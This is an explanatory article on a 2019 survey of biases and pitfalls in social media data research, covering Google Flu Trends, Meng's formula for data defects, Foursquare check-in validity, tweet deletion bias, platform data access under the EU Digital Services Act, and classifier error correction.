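# Olteanu, Castillo, Diaz and Kıcıman's survey of biases and pitfalls in social data research

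## What is social data, and what problem was the survey meant to solve?

*Social Data* (2019) is a review article by Alexandra Olteanu, Carlos Castillo, Fernando Diaz and Emre Kıcıman. It covers the errors researchers can make when they draw conclusions from records of online behaviour, and the ethical limits on such research. The article uses "social data" as an umbrella term for digital traces that users leave or that others create about them, with an emphasis on what people write to communicate. Examples include posts, comments, Wikipedia edits, search queries, clicks and links between accounts.

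Researchers value these records because questionnaires and user studies can rarely match their scale and detail, and have used them to study elections, health and the spread of disease. But most of the records were created for reasons unrelated to research. Unlike a pollster, who decides whom to ask and how to word the question, a researcher who downloads a million posts has to work out afterwards who wrote them and why.

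When the article appeared, Olteanu worked at Microsoft Research in New York and Montreal, Diaz at Microsoft Research in Montreal, Kıcıman at Microsoft Research in Redmond, and Castillo at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. Olteanu conceived the review and did the initial writing. Microsoft Research dates the preprint, also titled *Social Data*, to 20 December 2016. Olteanu, Kıcıman and Castillo (2018) presented the material in a tutorial, *A Critical Review of Online Social Data*, at the WSDM conference on web search and data mining in February 2018. The Web Conference also hosted a tutorial on the subject, *A Critical Review of Social Data* (2018). *Frontiers in Big Data* received the manuscript on 26 February 2019 and published it on 11 July. The handling editor, Jürgen Pfeffer, had co-written one of the earlier warnings about social media research.

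### The dispute over size

In June 2008 Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, published an essay called "The End of Theory". He argued that researchers no longer needed to know why people behave as they do, because they could now track what people do in enormous detail: "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves." One of the immediate objections was CITP's *The End of Theory?* (2008), a blog post of 26 June from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, which called the essay a new low point for the magazine's accuracy.

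A few months after Anderson's essay, Google Flu Trends seemed to prove it right. The system estimated how much influenza was going around from what people typed into the search engine. Google's engineers counted how often Americans had entered each of 50 million common queries, week by week, between 2003 and 2008. They compared every query separately with the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had reported in nine regions, and kept the 45 queries that fit best. They used no knowledge of influenza to select them. On 42 weeks of data that the engineers had held back, the estimates correlated with the CDC's figures at 0.97 on average, and they were ready one to two weeks sooner. Olteanu and colleagues present Anderson's essay "in the light of" this early success, but Google's paper did not appear until November 2008, after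 the essay.

Flu Trends then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season, and Google revised the model. In February 2013 *Nature* reported that the system was predicting more than double the proportion of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the CDC reported. A March 2014 paper in *Science* showed that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013, and that they exceeded the actual level by more than 50% in the 2011–2012 season. Three-week-old CDC reports indicated current flu levels more accurately than Flu Trends did.

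The team offered two explanations. First, Google had matched 50 million candidate queries to only 1,152 data points, so some queries were bound to fit by chance or because they followed the winter rather than the flu, as searches for high school basketball did. Second, Google had kept changing its search engine. From 2011 it suggested further searches to users, and from 2012 it returned possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever and cough. Both changes probably altered what people typed. The team inferred this second explanation from the pattern of the errors, since Google never published the 45 queries and nobody outside the company could rebuild the system.

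The search data was still useful as a supplement to the CDC's data, though not as a replacement for it. A model that combined Flu Trends with older CDC data had a mean absolute error of 0.232 percentage points, compared with 0.311 for the older CDC data alone and 0.486 for Flu Trends alone.

Some critics had raised concerns before the failure became public. In 2012 danah boyd and Kate Crawford argued that a dataset of any size has limits and biases, and that people who do not spell these out will misread it. Castillo (2022), in *Biases in Research Using Social Data*, a set of teaching slides drawn from the survey, contrasts their words with Anderson's. Tufekci (2014), in *Big Questions for Social Media Big Data*, objected that researchers relied too heavily on one platform, Twitter, and selected tweets by hashtag without a clear idea of the population those tweets came from. Tufekci also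 pointed to behaviour that software cannot easily detect, such as users posting a screenshot of a text instead of the text itself.

Ruths and Pfeffer (2014), in *Social media for large studies of behavior*, called for higher methodological standards and drew up a checklist that begins with measuring the biases that come from a platform's design, users and storage policies. In The Conversation's *Studying society via social media is not so simple*, they described the kind of study they had in mind, in which a researcher hears of the Boston Marathon bombing, runs a program for some hours or days to collect tweets containing the word "Boston", and then analyzes them. Ruths was optimistic that the problems could be fixed, noting in a McGill University statement that pollsters had improved their methods after the 1948 headline "Dewey Defeats Truman", which followed polls that had under-sampled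 Truman's supporters.

By the time Olteanu and colleagues wrote their survey, the field had plenty of warnings, but researchers did not have "enough agreement on a vocabulary or taxonomy" for the biases and pitfalls of this work. Most of the evidence was scattered through studies designed to answer other questions. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had classified bias in computer systems in 1996, but social data has problems of its own. For instance, the customs of an online community affect what its members post. The survey collects the evidence and sorts it by type of bias. It defines each type and describes the kind of research it damages and the forms in which it commonly appears. The survey is meant for anyone who wants to examine their own work or somebody else's.

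### What a study is for, and how it can fail

Olteanu and colleagues argue that researchers can't judge a dataset without knowing what question they will use it to answer, so the survey begins with the researcher's goal. Type I research is about the platforms themselves, such as how a meme spreads or how a site could rank its search results better. Type II research uses data from platforms to learn about the world outside them, such as the course of an epidemic or the political preferences of young women. A flaw that matters a great deal in Type II research can hardly matter at all in Type I. For example, a team that wants to improve the order of photos on one sharing site does not need its results to hold on any other site.

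Olteanu, Castillo, Diaz and Kıcıman define data bias as a "systematic distortion in the sampled data that compromises its representativeness." This is a statistical definition about the gap between a sample and what it should represent, and it leaves open whether the gap is unfair to anyone. The sample is often meant to represent a target population, the people researchers want to draw conclusions about, but it can also be meant to represent a body of content or a pattern of behaviour. The definition also makes bias relative, since a researcher can usually detect a distortion only by comparing one dataset with another.

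The survey groups threats to a study's conclusions, such as a distorted sample, under three kinds of validity. It illustrates them with the example of a researcher who uses posts to test whether self-esteem rises with age.

- **Construct validity** asks whether a measurement captures the concept it is meant to capture. Confident wording in a post may reflect self-esteem, or it may only reflect how people on that site are expected to talk.
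- **Internal validity** asks whether the analysis leads correctly from the measurements to the conclusion. It fails if a text filter has accidentally removed the words that express confidence, or if the software learned to recognise self-esteem from young people's posts only.
- **External validity** asks whether the finding holds for other people, platforms, settings or times. The people who chose this platform may differ from everyone else, and they may behave differently when they are offline.

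External validity includes whether a finding still holds over time. The survey cites Google Flu Trends, which relied on search queries that had once tracked the flu but later stopped doing so.

### The dyslexia example

Olteanu and colleagues illustrate the framework with a hypothetical researcher who wants to know how common dyslexia is in each region of a country and looks for writing errors in social media posts. This is Type II research, because dyslexia exists outside the platforms. Construct validity is a problem because dyslexia often, but not always, shows in the way people write, so the study can at best capture the kind that does. For internal validity, the researcher has to establish how well the text analysis detects that kind. For external validity, the researcher has to list whatever might keep the results from applying to the whole country.

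The researcher next considers where the data come from. Social media users may be younger than the population at large. People take more care over spelling in some situations than in others, and norms differ between a job-search site and an anonymous forum. Spell-checkers matter even more, particularly when they are on by default, because they correct mistakes before anyone can collect them. Dyslexia would appear less common in a region where more people used them.

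The researcher's own decisions can do similar damage. A search for posts containing the word "restaurant" will miss those that spell it "restaraunt", and so lose the writers the study is about. Routine cleaning, which standardises spelling to make text easier to process, would then erase the errors in the remaining posts. In the analysis, the researcher still has to distinguish dyslexia from haste, poor schooling or a second language, and the survey suggests using a sample of texts by people known to have dyslexia.

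The example is hypothetical and has no numbers, so it can't show which of these problems would distort the answer most. It does show that they affect the data at different points. Collecting more posts would solve none of them, because the additional posts would pass through the same spell-checkers and the same search.

### Why more data does not cure bias

Olteanu and colleagues rely largely on quotations to argue that size alone does not fix the problems in a dataset. One source is a 2014 *Financial Times* article by Tim Harford, in which the statistician David Spiegelhalter said that the problems of small data "don't disappear because you've got lots of the stuff. They get worse." For a formal treatment, they refer readers to *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), by the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng. An agency had asked Meng whether it should put more trust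 in a survey of 5% of a population or in administrative records that covered 80% of it.

Meng's answer starts from a simple piece of bookkeeping. Give every person in the population a 1 if the dataset contains them and a 0 if it does not. The average of these marks is f, the share of the population that the dataset covers. The average answer in the dataset then differs from the average in the whole population by the covariance between the marks and the answers, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the marks is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f leaves:

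error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between being in the dataset and the answer a person would give, and σ is the spread of answers in the population. The formula is exact because it follows from algebra alone, without assumptions about how the data were collected.

Meng applies it to the 2016 US presidential election. About 231.6 million people were eligible to vote, and Meng imagines a dataset of the voting intentions of 1% of them, or 2.3 million people. For a question that divides the population evenly, σ is 0.5. With a ρ of 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A simple random sample of about 400 people has a typical error of the same size.

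If 0.95% of a candidate's supporters respond to a survey and 1.05% of everyone else does, a candidate with exactly half the vote will show up in the data with 47.5%. The correlation between supporting the candidate and responding is only about −0.005 in this case. Meng found a correlation of about this size for Trump voters in a large online survey from 2016.

Applying the formula to larger shares of the same population shows how slowly size makes up for the defect:

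| Share of population observed | Records | Error, in percentage points | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 million | 2.5 | about 400 |
| 50% | 116 million | 0.25 | about 40,000 |
| 99% | 229 million | 0.025 | about 3.9 million |

More data does reduce the error if ρ stays the same, but it also makes the researcher more overconfident. The usual formula for a standard error accounts only for random sampling error. For 2.3 million records it gives 0.03 percentage points, roughly one seventy-fifth of the actual error in Meng's case. With the same ρ and the same 1% share in a country one hundredth the size, the error would still be 2.5 points, but only about seven or eight times the standard error. Meng summarises this as a paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University,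 attributes the problem to error bars that include only sampling error. Random sampling avoids the problem because it keeps ρ close to zero, and closer still in larger populations.

The formula sometimes favours the larger source. Meng compares records that cover 80% of a population with a 1% survey in which 60% of people respond. The records give the better estimate unless their correlation ρ is about 26 times as large as the survey's. A researcher who knew both correlations could work out which source to trust.

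Unfortunately, ρ cannot be calculated from the dataset alone. Everyone in the dataset was included, so inclusion doesn't vary and can't be correlated with the answers. Meng could calculate ρ for 2016 only because the election had revealed the true result. Most studies of social data never get such a check, but they still need one. *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026), a review of twenty editions of the main conference on web and social media research, still points out that researchers with large datasets must specify whose behaviour they observe.

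Meng's formula also applies only where the recorded answers are true, which limits its use for social data more than for polls. In the dyslexia study, a researcher who obtained every post by every person in the country would have an f of 1 and, by the formula, no error. The researcher would know how often people make writing errors online, but still wouldn't know how many of them have dyslexia.

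## Which distortions are in the data before a researcher collects it?

In the dyslexia example, spell-checkers change the posts before the researcher sees them. *Social Data* sorts distortions that arise this early into ten categories. The first six in the table are general biases, which can appear in any social dataset, and the other four come from the platform or from outside it. The last column lists the kinds of validity each one threatens, according to the survey.

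| Category | What it means | Validity threatened |
|---|---|---|
| Population bias | The users in the data differ from the target population | External, sometimes internal |
| Behavioural bias | People act differently on different platforms or in different settings | External |
| Content production bias | Users differ in what they write and how they write it | External |
| Linking bias | Networks built from online connections or interactions differ from one another and from offline networks | External |
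| Temporal bias | The users or their behaviour change over time | Internal and external |
| Redundancy | One item appears in several copies or near-copies | Internal and external |
| Functional bias | A platform's features and algorithms shape what users do | External |
| Normative bias | A platform's written or unwritten rules shape what users do | External |
| External bias | Culture, news events and other outside factors shape the data | Construct, internal and external |
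| Non-individual accounts | An organisation or a program runs the account | Internal and external |

The categories overlap. Content production and linking biases are kinds of behavioural bias, since writing and connecting are user behaviours. Functional and normative biases cause population and behavioural biases, because a platform's design and customs affect who joins and how they act. The people who join then help to set the customs.

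Separating the causes from the effects is useful because they call for different remedies. If a platform has too few older users, a researcher can give more weight to the ones it has, but weighting doesn't correct for a feature that changes how users of every age behave.

### Who is on a platform and what they do there

People choose which platforms to join, and their age, gender, race, income and internet skills all correlate with the choice. *Social Data* cites a 2011 study by Mislove and colleagues, which found that men and city-dwellers were over-represented on Twitter, and a 2013 study by Ottoni and colleagues, which found that women were over-represented on Pinterest. Such imbalances matter most in Type II research, which uses platform data to study the outside world.

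Researchers often can't measure the gap, because most users do not state their age or education. A researcher who wants to study the views of young graduates may have to use a proxy, such as users who name a university in their profile. Cohen and Ruths showed in 2013 that models for predicting political orientation performed very differently depending on which users served as the proxy population.

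Two datasets can differ even when they cover the same people. In 2014, De Choudhury and colleagues compared the health information people searched for with what they shared, and found that both varied with the medical condition, including its severity. A count of posts about an illness therefore partly measures how willing people are to discuss it. People who only read leave no posts, and others censor themselves because they fear harassment or want privacy.

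What people write about also depends on who they are. Olteanu, Weber and Gatica-Perez (2016), in *Characterizing the Demographics Behind the #BlackLivesMatter Movement*, collected 3.54 million tweets with that hashtag from about 880,000 accounts. They paid online workers to judge users' race, gender and age from screenshots of some 6,000 profiles. African Americans were the largest group, and made up as much as 60% of the individuals who had posted more than 25 of the tweets. About 62% of all the accounts had posted only one. A researcher who counted tweets instead of people would give the most active users far more weight. The demographic figures describe how the profiles looked to strangers, and users may describe themselves differently.

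Linking bias affects studies of influence and of how information spreads. In 2009 Wilson and colleagues found that a network of users' declared connections was significantly denser than a network of their actual interactions. A researcher who traced a rumour through the declared network would see many routes that people rarely used.

### How design and norms change the record

When Facebook made the box for replies smaller, users wrote shorter replies, faster and more often. A researcher who compared replies from before and after, without knowing about the smaller box, could easily conclude that the users themselves had changed. Ranking algorithms cause a similar problem, because people can only click on what a platform shows them. Hannak and colleagues found in 2013 that about 12% of Google search results differed because of personalisation.

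The best measurement of how a platform's features can distort a dataset comes from Foursquare, an app on which users "checked in" to the places they visited. Foursquare gave users badges for achievements such as checking in at five different coffee shops, and gave the title of "mayor" to whoever had checked in most often at a place over 60 days. Researchers had been using check-ins as a record of people's movements.

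Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2013), in *On the Validity of Geosocial Mobility Traces*, tested whether Foursquare check-ins reliably record users' movements. Between January and July 2013, 244 Foursquare users installed an app that logged their position every minute, for two weeks on average. The team counted a visit whenever a user stayed in one place for at least six minutes. A check-in matched a visit if the two were within 500 metres and 30 minutes of each other. Of the 14,297 check-ins, 10,772 (75%) matched no visit, and 89% of the 30,835 visits had no matching check-in.

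Not all of the unmatched check-ins were false. Users made 5,715 of them, or 40% of all check-ins, from more than 500 metres away. They made another 2,176 while visiting a different place nearby, and 1,782 while moving at more than four miles an hour, passing the place without staying. The remaining tenth of the unmatched check-ins fitted no pattern. Users with more badges made a larger share of their check-ins from a distance (correlation 0.49). This suggests, but can't establish, that the rewards encouraged false check-ins.

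The volunteers also used Foursquare unusually heavily. In April 2015 Wang, Schoenebeck and colleagues, in *Will Check-in for Badges*, surveyed 23 of them along with 108 users from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The 23 volunteers had checked in about 1,770 times on average, compared with about 600 for the Mechanical Turk users. Some 59% of the volunteers admitted to at least one type of false or superfluous check-in, compared with 41% of the Mechanical Turk users. *Social Data* gives the 75% as a figure for Foursquare check-ins in general, but it is probably too high for typical users. The follow-up survey can't be used to correct it, because it measured how many people had ever made such check-ins, not how many check-ins were false or superfluous.

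The Mechanical Turk users most often named badges, discounts and mayorships as their reasons for making these check-ins. Their usual reasons for not checking in somewhere were that the place was uninteresting (59%) or private (56%). They most often left out home and work, so check-ins miss much of an ordinary day.

The survey classifies functional biases as a threat to external validity, but the Foursquare results also show a problem with construct validity, because a check-in is a poor measure of a visit even for the people in the dataset.

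Norms can distort behaviour without any change to the software. Peddinti and colleagues found in 2014 that Twitter users who gave their real names were less likely to post about sensitive topics than users with pseudonyms. *Social Data* calls this kind of reaction an "online" Hawthorne effect, after people's tendency to act differently when they know someone is watching. The watchers may be other users, the platform's staff or researchers. Some users also try to avoid algorithms. Tufekci mentions subtweeting, or writing about people without naming them, which hides a post from anyone who searches for the name.

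External biases are named for their origin outside the platform, and they can threaten any of the three kinds of validity. Yang and colleagues found in 2011 that a user's country was a key predictor of how they asked and answered questions online. Events such as earthquakes or Ramadan change how much people post and what they say. The survey also includes deliberate manipulation in this category, such as fake reviews and campaigns in which people repeatedly search for a phrase and click on one link to tie the two together. The category is so broad that it is mainly useful as a reminder to look for causes beyond the platform.

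### Organisations, bots and copies

Researchers often assume that every account belongs to one person. In the #BlackLivesMatter data, organisations ran 5.0% of a random sample of 2,000 accounts, but 11.1% of the accounts that had posted more than 25 tweets. The average organisation posted about 3.5 times as many tweets as the average individual. At that rate, the 5% of accounts run by organisations would have produced roughly 16% of the tweets.

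*Social Data* also reports that organisational accounts produced over 60% of the content in an earlier study, co-written by Olteanu, of tweets about 26 crises. The study does not really show this, because the workers who labelled the tweets could not see who had posted them and judged only where the information came from. A private user who passed on a television report therefore counted as media. The average shares for media, governments, charities and businesses also add up to only 53%.

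In the crisis tweets, the three most repeated messages and their near-copies made up 20% to 22% of the tweets that carried information from governments and charities. A researcher who treats each copy as a separate opinion will overstate how many people hold it. But people may repost a message because they think it is important, and deleting the copies removes that information.

Bots, or automated accounts, add to the copied content in the data. Some attach popular hashtags to unrelated posts to get attention, so researchers who search for those hashtags collect these posts too. Others are useful, such as accounts that post weather warnings. The survey also describes "cyborgs", a term from a 2012 study by Chu and colleagues for accounts that mix manual and automated posts. Cyborgs are particularly hard to detect. If a researcher finds one and removes it, the dataset loses a real person's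 posts, but keeping it means counting a program's output as human behaviour.

Even perfect bot detection would not recover the data that would have existed without bots, because people respond to what bots post and whom they befriend. A person can also now publish by hand a post that a language model wrote, and the 2019 categories do not cover this case well. The account is a person's, but the wording is weak evidence of how that person writes or feels, much as corrected spelling is weak evidence in the dyslexia study.

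### Posts that disappear

Some temporal biases follow daily and weekly cycles. In 2014, Kıcıman and colleagues used tweets with location data to infer neighbourhood boundaries, and found that these differed between day and night and between weekdays and weekends. Researchers can miss such patterns if their dataset covers only a few days or if they aggregate several months of data.

Datasets also decay, because users delete posts and platforms suspend accounts. This affects researchers who collect posts long after an event and those who try to repeat a study. Platforms often forbid sharing the posts themselves, so researchers share lists of post IDs, and others can download only the posts that remain.

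Almuhimedi, Wilson and colleagues (2013), in *Tweets are forever*, recorded 1.6 million deleted tweets from 292,000 users over one week, about 2.4% of what those users had posted. (*Social Data* gives the number of users as about 300 million, which is about a thousand times too high.) The deleted tweets differed from the others in their emotional vocabulary, their conversational aspects, the apps used to post them and the days they appeared. The team found no substantial differences in the other respects it could analyse.

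A one-week window captures only the quickest deletions. In 2016, Gummadi, Kate and their colleagues found that more than 28% of six-year-old public tweets were no longer accessible. Missing posts bias a dataset if they differ from the ones that remain. Earlier research on 30 event datasets had suggested that the two groups were similar, at least in their wording.

Elmas (2023), in *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies*, checked whether the losses could change a study's findings. The Internet Archive had saved a 1% sample of all tweets as people posted them, including those that later vanished. Elmas drew a random control sample of 3.48 million tweets from 2020 and built topic-specific datasets by searching the archive for keywords, as a researcher would. In October 2021, Elmas tried to download all these tweets again.

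After 10 to 22 months, only 61% of the control sample was still available. Losses varied by topic. About 70% of tweets about the iPhone 12 launch were still available, but only 15% of those about the QAnon conspiracy theory were. Age can't explain that gap, since both sets date from 2020. In January 2021, Twitter announced that it had suspended 70,000 accounts for promoting QAnon content. Age probably does contribute to losses elsewhere, because the 2016 datasets had all lost more than half their tweets.

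Elmas measured political leaning by scoring users on whom they followed, from −5 (most Democratic) to +5 (most Republican). After the losses, the control sample's average fell from 0.15 to −0.23, and the cutoff for its most Republican quarter fell from 1.5 to 0.2. The method could score only 15% of the control tweets, so it gives little information about users who follow no political accounts. The shift was larger in the control sample than in most of the topic datasets, so a researcher could encounter it without choosing a controversial subject.

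Harmful content changed less. Elmas used software to flag hate speech, and the share of flagged tweets fell by at most 4.3 percentage points, from 17.5% to 13.2%. In the QAnon set it rose by 5.4 points. Elmas suggests that Twitter had removed the believers, whose posts may have been positive in tone, and left their critics. The change in topics fits this explanation, since the missing tweets about conspiracy theories contained slogans supporting them, while the surviving ones often contained the words "conspiracy theory". Someone who collected the tweets in late 2021 could have concluded that most people who discussed these theories rejected them.

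Elmas also repeated part of a study of how 2.6 million tweets from 2018 and 2019 portrayed immigration. About 57% of the tweets remained, including about 65% of those that depicted immigrants as heroes or victims but only 46% of those that depicted them as threats. The remaining tweets were therefore friendlier to immigrants than the original set, though threat was still the most common of the three portrayals. A study of the remaining tweets would have ranked the portrayals in much the same order but underestimated how common hostility was.

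In the datasets from 2019 onwards, suspensions accounted for 54% of the missing tweets, deletions by users for 34% and accounts becoming private for 10%. Losses therefore depend heavily on how strictly a platform enforces its rules at the time, so the rate in one period does not reliably predict the rate in another. Elmas, who studied only Twitter, recommends that researchers collect posts as they appear and report the collection date. Because live collection also preserves posts that people later withdrew, Elmas published only the tweets' ID numbers and aggregate results.

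## What goes wrong when researchers collect, process and interpret the data?

Elmas's advice to collect posts as they appear works only if the platform provides access to them. *Social Data* covers access as part of data collection, then discusses processing, analysis and interpretation. Researchers can rarely change how a platform works, but they make most of the decisions at these later stages themselves.

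### Collection

Much of the research relies on Twitter. Tufekci called the platform a "model organism", biologists' term for a species, such as the fruit fly, that they study partly because it is convenient. Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026), in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*, attribute Twitter's role largely to its data being easier for researchers to get than other platforms'.

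Even a cooperative platform records only some of what its users do. It keeps posts and purchases because it needs them to operate, but it may not record what people read. Researchers who measure interest in a topic by counting posts can therefore get a different answer from those who count readers. Some companies also show different content to suspected data collectors than to ordinary users.

Twitter's free APIs returned only a sample of its tweets, and the company did not document what the sample contained. Morstatter and Pfeffer (2013) called this lack of documentation the essential drawback of the service in *Is the Sample Good Enough?* González-Bailón, Wang and colleagues (2012) compared two of the APIs in *Assessing the Bias in Communication Networks Sampled from Twitter*. From 30 April to 30 May 2012, they collected tweets about protests marking the first anniversary of Spain's *indignados*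 movement against spending cuts. They used four hashtags to collect one sample from the search API, which covered the previous week and limited the number of requests. They used 70 hashtags to collect the other from the stream API, which delivered tweets as people posted them. They then mapped who had mentioned or retweeted whom in each sample.

The search sample was smaller and over-represented the most central users, especially in the network of mentions. Someone who used it to study how the protest spread would have overestimated the role of a few prominent accounts. The two samples were collected with different APIs and different lists of hashtags, so the comparison can't fully separate the effects of the two. But the two most common hashtags appeared in about three quarters of the messages, so the longer list probably explains only part of the difference. The larger sample also lacked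 2.5% of the tweets in the smaller one.

*When is it Biased?* (2014) used the "Firehose", Twitter's complete and expensive feed, as the standard of comparison. Tweets from the Sample API, which accepted no search terms, behaved like a random 1% of the total, while the stream that researchers filtered by keyword was sometimes biased. If a topic makes up 10% of all tweets, searching the random sample for it yields 0.1% of all tweets. The filtered stream yields up to 1%, ten times as many, but with an unknown bias. By Meng's formula, the smaller dataset could easily be more accurate.

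Search terms can distort a sample even when the API does not, and according to *Social Data*, their choice can affect the resulting network more than the API's limits do. Keyword searches tend to over-represent traditional media, while searches by location favour people in large cities. At most 3% of tweets carried a geotag, a label giving the place of posting. Researchers often use geotags as a proxy for where people live, but Johnson and colleagues found in 2016 that this was right only about 75% of the time on three platforms. Opposing groups often use different hashtags for the same event, so a hashtag search can favour one side. It also misses anyone who uses no hashtags.

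### Access to platform data in late 2026

Researchers have since lost the access that most of this work depended on. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Twitter, now X, withdrew its free API for academic researchers in 2023. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers had used to study its platforms.

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 gives researchers a legal right to request data. Article 40 covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of covered services in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains that researchers apply directly to the platform for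 public data but must ask a national regulator to approve them as "vetted researchers" to get non-public data.

Vetted researchers may request data only to study systemic risks in the EU, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). These are risks that arise from a platform's design or use, such as harm to elections or children. The hypothetical dyslexia study would probably not qualify, because it uses the platforms only to learn about the population.

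The route to non-public data opened on 29 October 2025, as the European Commission's *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms* (2025) announced. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, quotes a Commission official as saying that no researcher had yet obtained any data. One team applied as soon as the portal opened and was rejected in February 2026. The regulator found that the team had failed five of seven criteria, including proof that its members were researchers, as the team recounts in the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026).

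Access to public data has also been disputed. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching the DSA's transparency rules. About €40 million was for obstructing researchers, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. X had defined eligibility too narrowly, set low quotas and prohibited scraping (automatically copying data from web pages). In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop forbidding them to scrape it. X has until January 2027 to carry it out. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) acknowledges that the board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient.

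Researchers can also ask users for their data. Since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has entitled people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them. Boeschoten, Ausloos and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for digital trace data collection through data donation*, propose that researchers recruit people as they would for a survey and ask them to download this copy. Software on the participant's device extracts the relevant variables, and the participant then decides whether to send them. Donated data can include private messages and viewing histories, which public APIs do not provide.

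Data donation also introduces selection bias. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 study of more than 900 German Facebook users, in which about 80% said they were willing to donate their data but only a third of those, or roughly 27% of everyone asked, succeeded. Users who trusted researchers were more likely to complete the donation, so a study of trust, for example, would start with a skewed sample.

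### Processing

Researchers clean data to remove errors, but cleaning can introduce new ones. Software that cuts words to their stems turns both the "leaves" of a tree and "leaving" into "leav". The way researchers handle blank values can also change their results. Suppose that 60 of 100 posts contain 50 words each and the other 40 are photos without text. The average post has 50 words if the researcher treats the missing text as unknown, but 30 if the researcher counts it as zero words.

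Researchers usually label the posts or the people who wrote them next. People who label profiles by hand tend to recognise gender more reliably than age, and their own backgrounds influence their answers. Automatic classifiers make mistakes too, and *Social Data* warns about studies that "classify first, and count later". One example is the 2011 study by Mislove and colleagues, which it cites elsewhere as evidence that men are over-represented on Twitter.

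A classifier can label most posts correctly and still greatly overstate how many are relevant. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 posts are relevant to a study. A classifier finds 80% of them, or 800, and wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,000, or 900. It has labelled 89% of the posts correctly, but the researcher counts 1,700 relevant posts and reports a share of 17%, when the true share is 10%. False alarms outnumber correct detections because there are nine times as many irrelevant posts as relevant ones.

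A researcher who knows both error rates can correct the total. If p is the true share, the classifier flags 0.80p + 0.10(1 − p) of all posts. Setting this equal to 0.17 and solving for p gives:

p = (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10, or 10%

Epidemiologists use the same formula to correct for imperfect diagnostic tests. The researcher must first estimate the error rates from hand-labelled posts, and small mistakes in those estimates make the corrected figure wrong too. If the false-alarm rate were entered as 9% instead of 10%, the formula would give 11.3%.

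The correction fails if the researcher uses the same error rates for groups whose rates differ. Suppose a second group also has a true share of 10%, but the classifier wrongly flags 20% of its irrelevant posts because its members write in a dialect that the software handles badly. The classifier now flags 26% of the group's posts, and the formula with the old rates gives an estimated share of 23%. The second group's share of relevant posts therefore appears to be more than twice the first's, though the two are equal. Blodgett and colleagues found that language-processing software performed worse on African-American English. Researchers can address the problem by measuring error rates separately for each group, but this requires knowing who belongs to which group.

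Aggregation can also change a result even when every record is correct. The same posts can show very different patterns depending on how researchers divide a country into regions, much as politicians can win seats by redrawing voting districts.

### Analysis and interpretation

In 2015 Liang and Fu tested ten known propositions from social media studies and could not replicate six of them. *Social Data* attributes this to differences in how researchers had collected, measured and analysed their data. The result suggests that some published findings depend heavily on the methods used, though ten propositions are too few to estimate how often findings in the field fail, and a failure with different methods does not prove that the original result was wrong. The survey also criticises researchers who try many variables and keep whichever work best, as Google did with its 50 million search queries.

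Some errors arise when researchers select data on the outcome they want to explain. Suppose 1,000 users include 100 journalists and 200 angry people, and the two traits are unrelated. Users post a certain hashtag if they have either trait. Twenty people have both, so a search for the hashtag finds 280 users. Only 20% of the journalists among them are angry, compared with 100% of the others. A researcher could conclude that journalists are unusually calm, although 20% of both groups are angry in the full population.

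Even a simple count can mislead if researchers do not check what they are counting. A study of pager messages from 11 September 2001 reported that anger rose during the day. In 2011 Pury showed that the increase came from a message sent repeatedly to a single pager.

Confounding, in which an unmeasured factor produces an apparent effect, is particularly hard to rule out in social networks. In 2007 Christakis and Fowler concluded that obesity spreads between friends. Critics replied that people may befriend others who are already like them, or that friends may live in the same surroundings. Under all three explanations, obese people would tend to have obese friends. Liang and Fu found a similar problem on Twitter, where the apparent link between web addresses and retweeting may have arisen because tweets with web addresses often contained hashtags too.

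Researchers who study how an event affects people often use posts to identify who experienced it. For example, they might search for "I was fired" to find people who lost their jobs. Many people never announce that they lost a job, and some who do are joking or lying. A comparison group will then include people who lost their jobs but did not post about it, which usually makes the effect of job loss look smaller than it is. Those who announced it may also differ from those who did not, in which case the result applies only to people who discuss such matters in public.

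The last problems concern metrics that stand in for what the researcher cares about. Search engines measure satisfaction by clicks, and researchers often treat sharing as a sign of approval, although people also share posts to ridicule them. Precision of 90%, meaning nine in ten flagged items are correct, may be good enough for finding pictures of cats but not for identifying criminals. A summary figure like this can also hide errors that mostly affect one group. Olteanu and colleagues recommend judging a system by its practical results, such as money or lives saved, but found that studies rarely do so.

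Other researchers could catch more of these mistakes if they had the data. Hutton and Henderson examined 505 papers from 2011 to 2013 that mentioned a social network, and found that only about 6% shared any data. Zimmer and Proferes reviewed 382 Twitter studies and found that about 5% used datasets that other researchers had collected. Both figures are more than a decade old, and platform rules against sharing are part of the reason researchers share so little data.

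### Ethics

Sharing more data would also expose the people in it. *Social Data* describes two extreme views of the ethics of research on social data. One is that this research can harm people just as clinical trials can, so it needs the same regulation. The other is that it is ordinary computing research, which develops methods and systems and has little direct effect on people.

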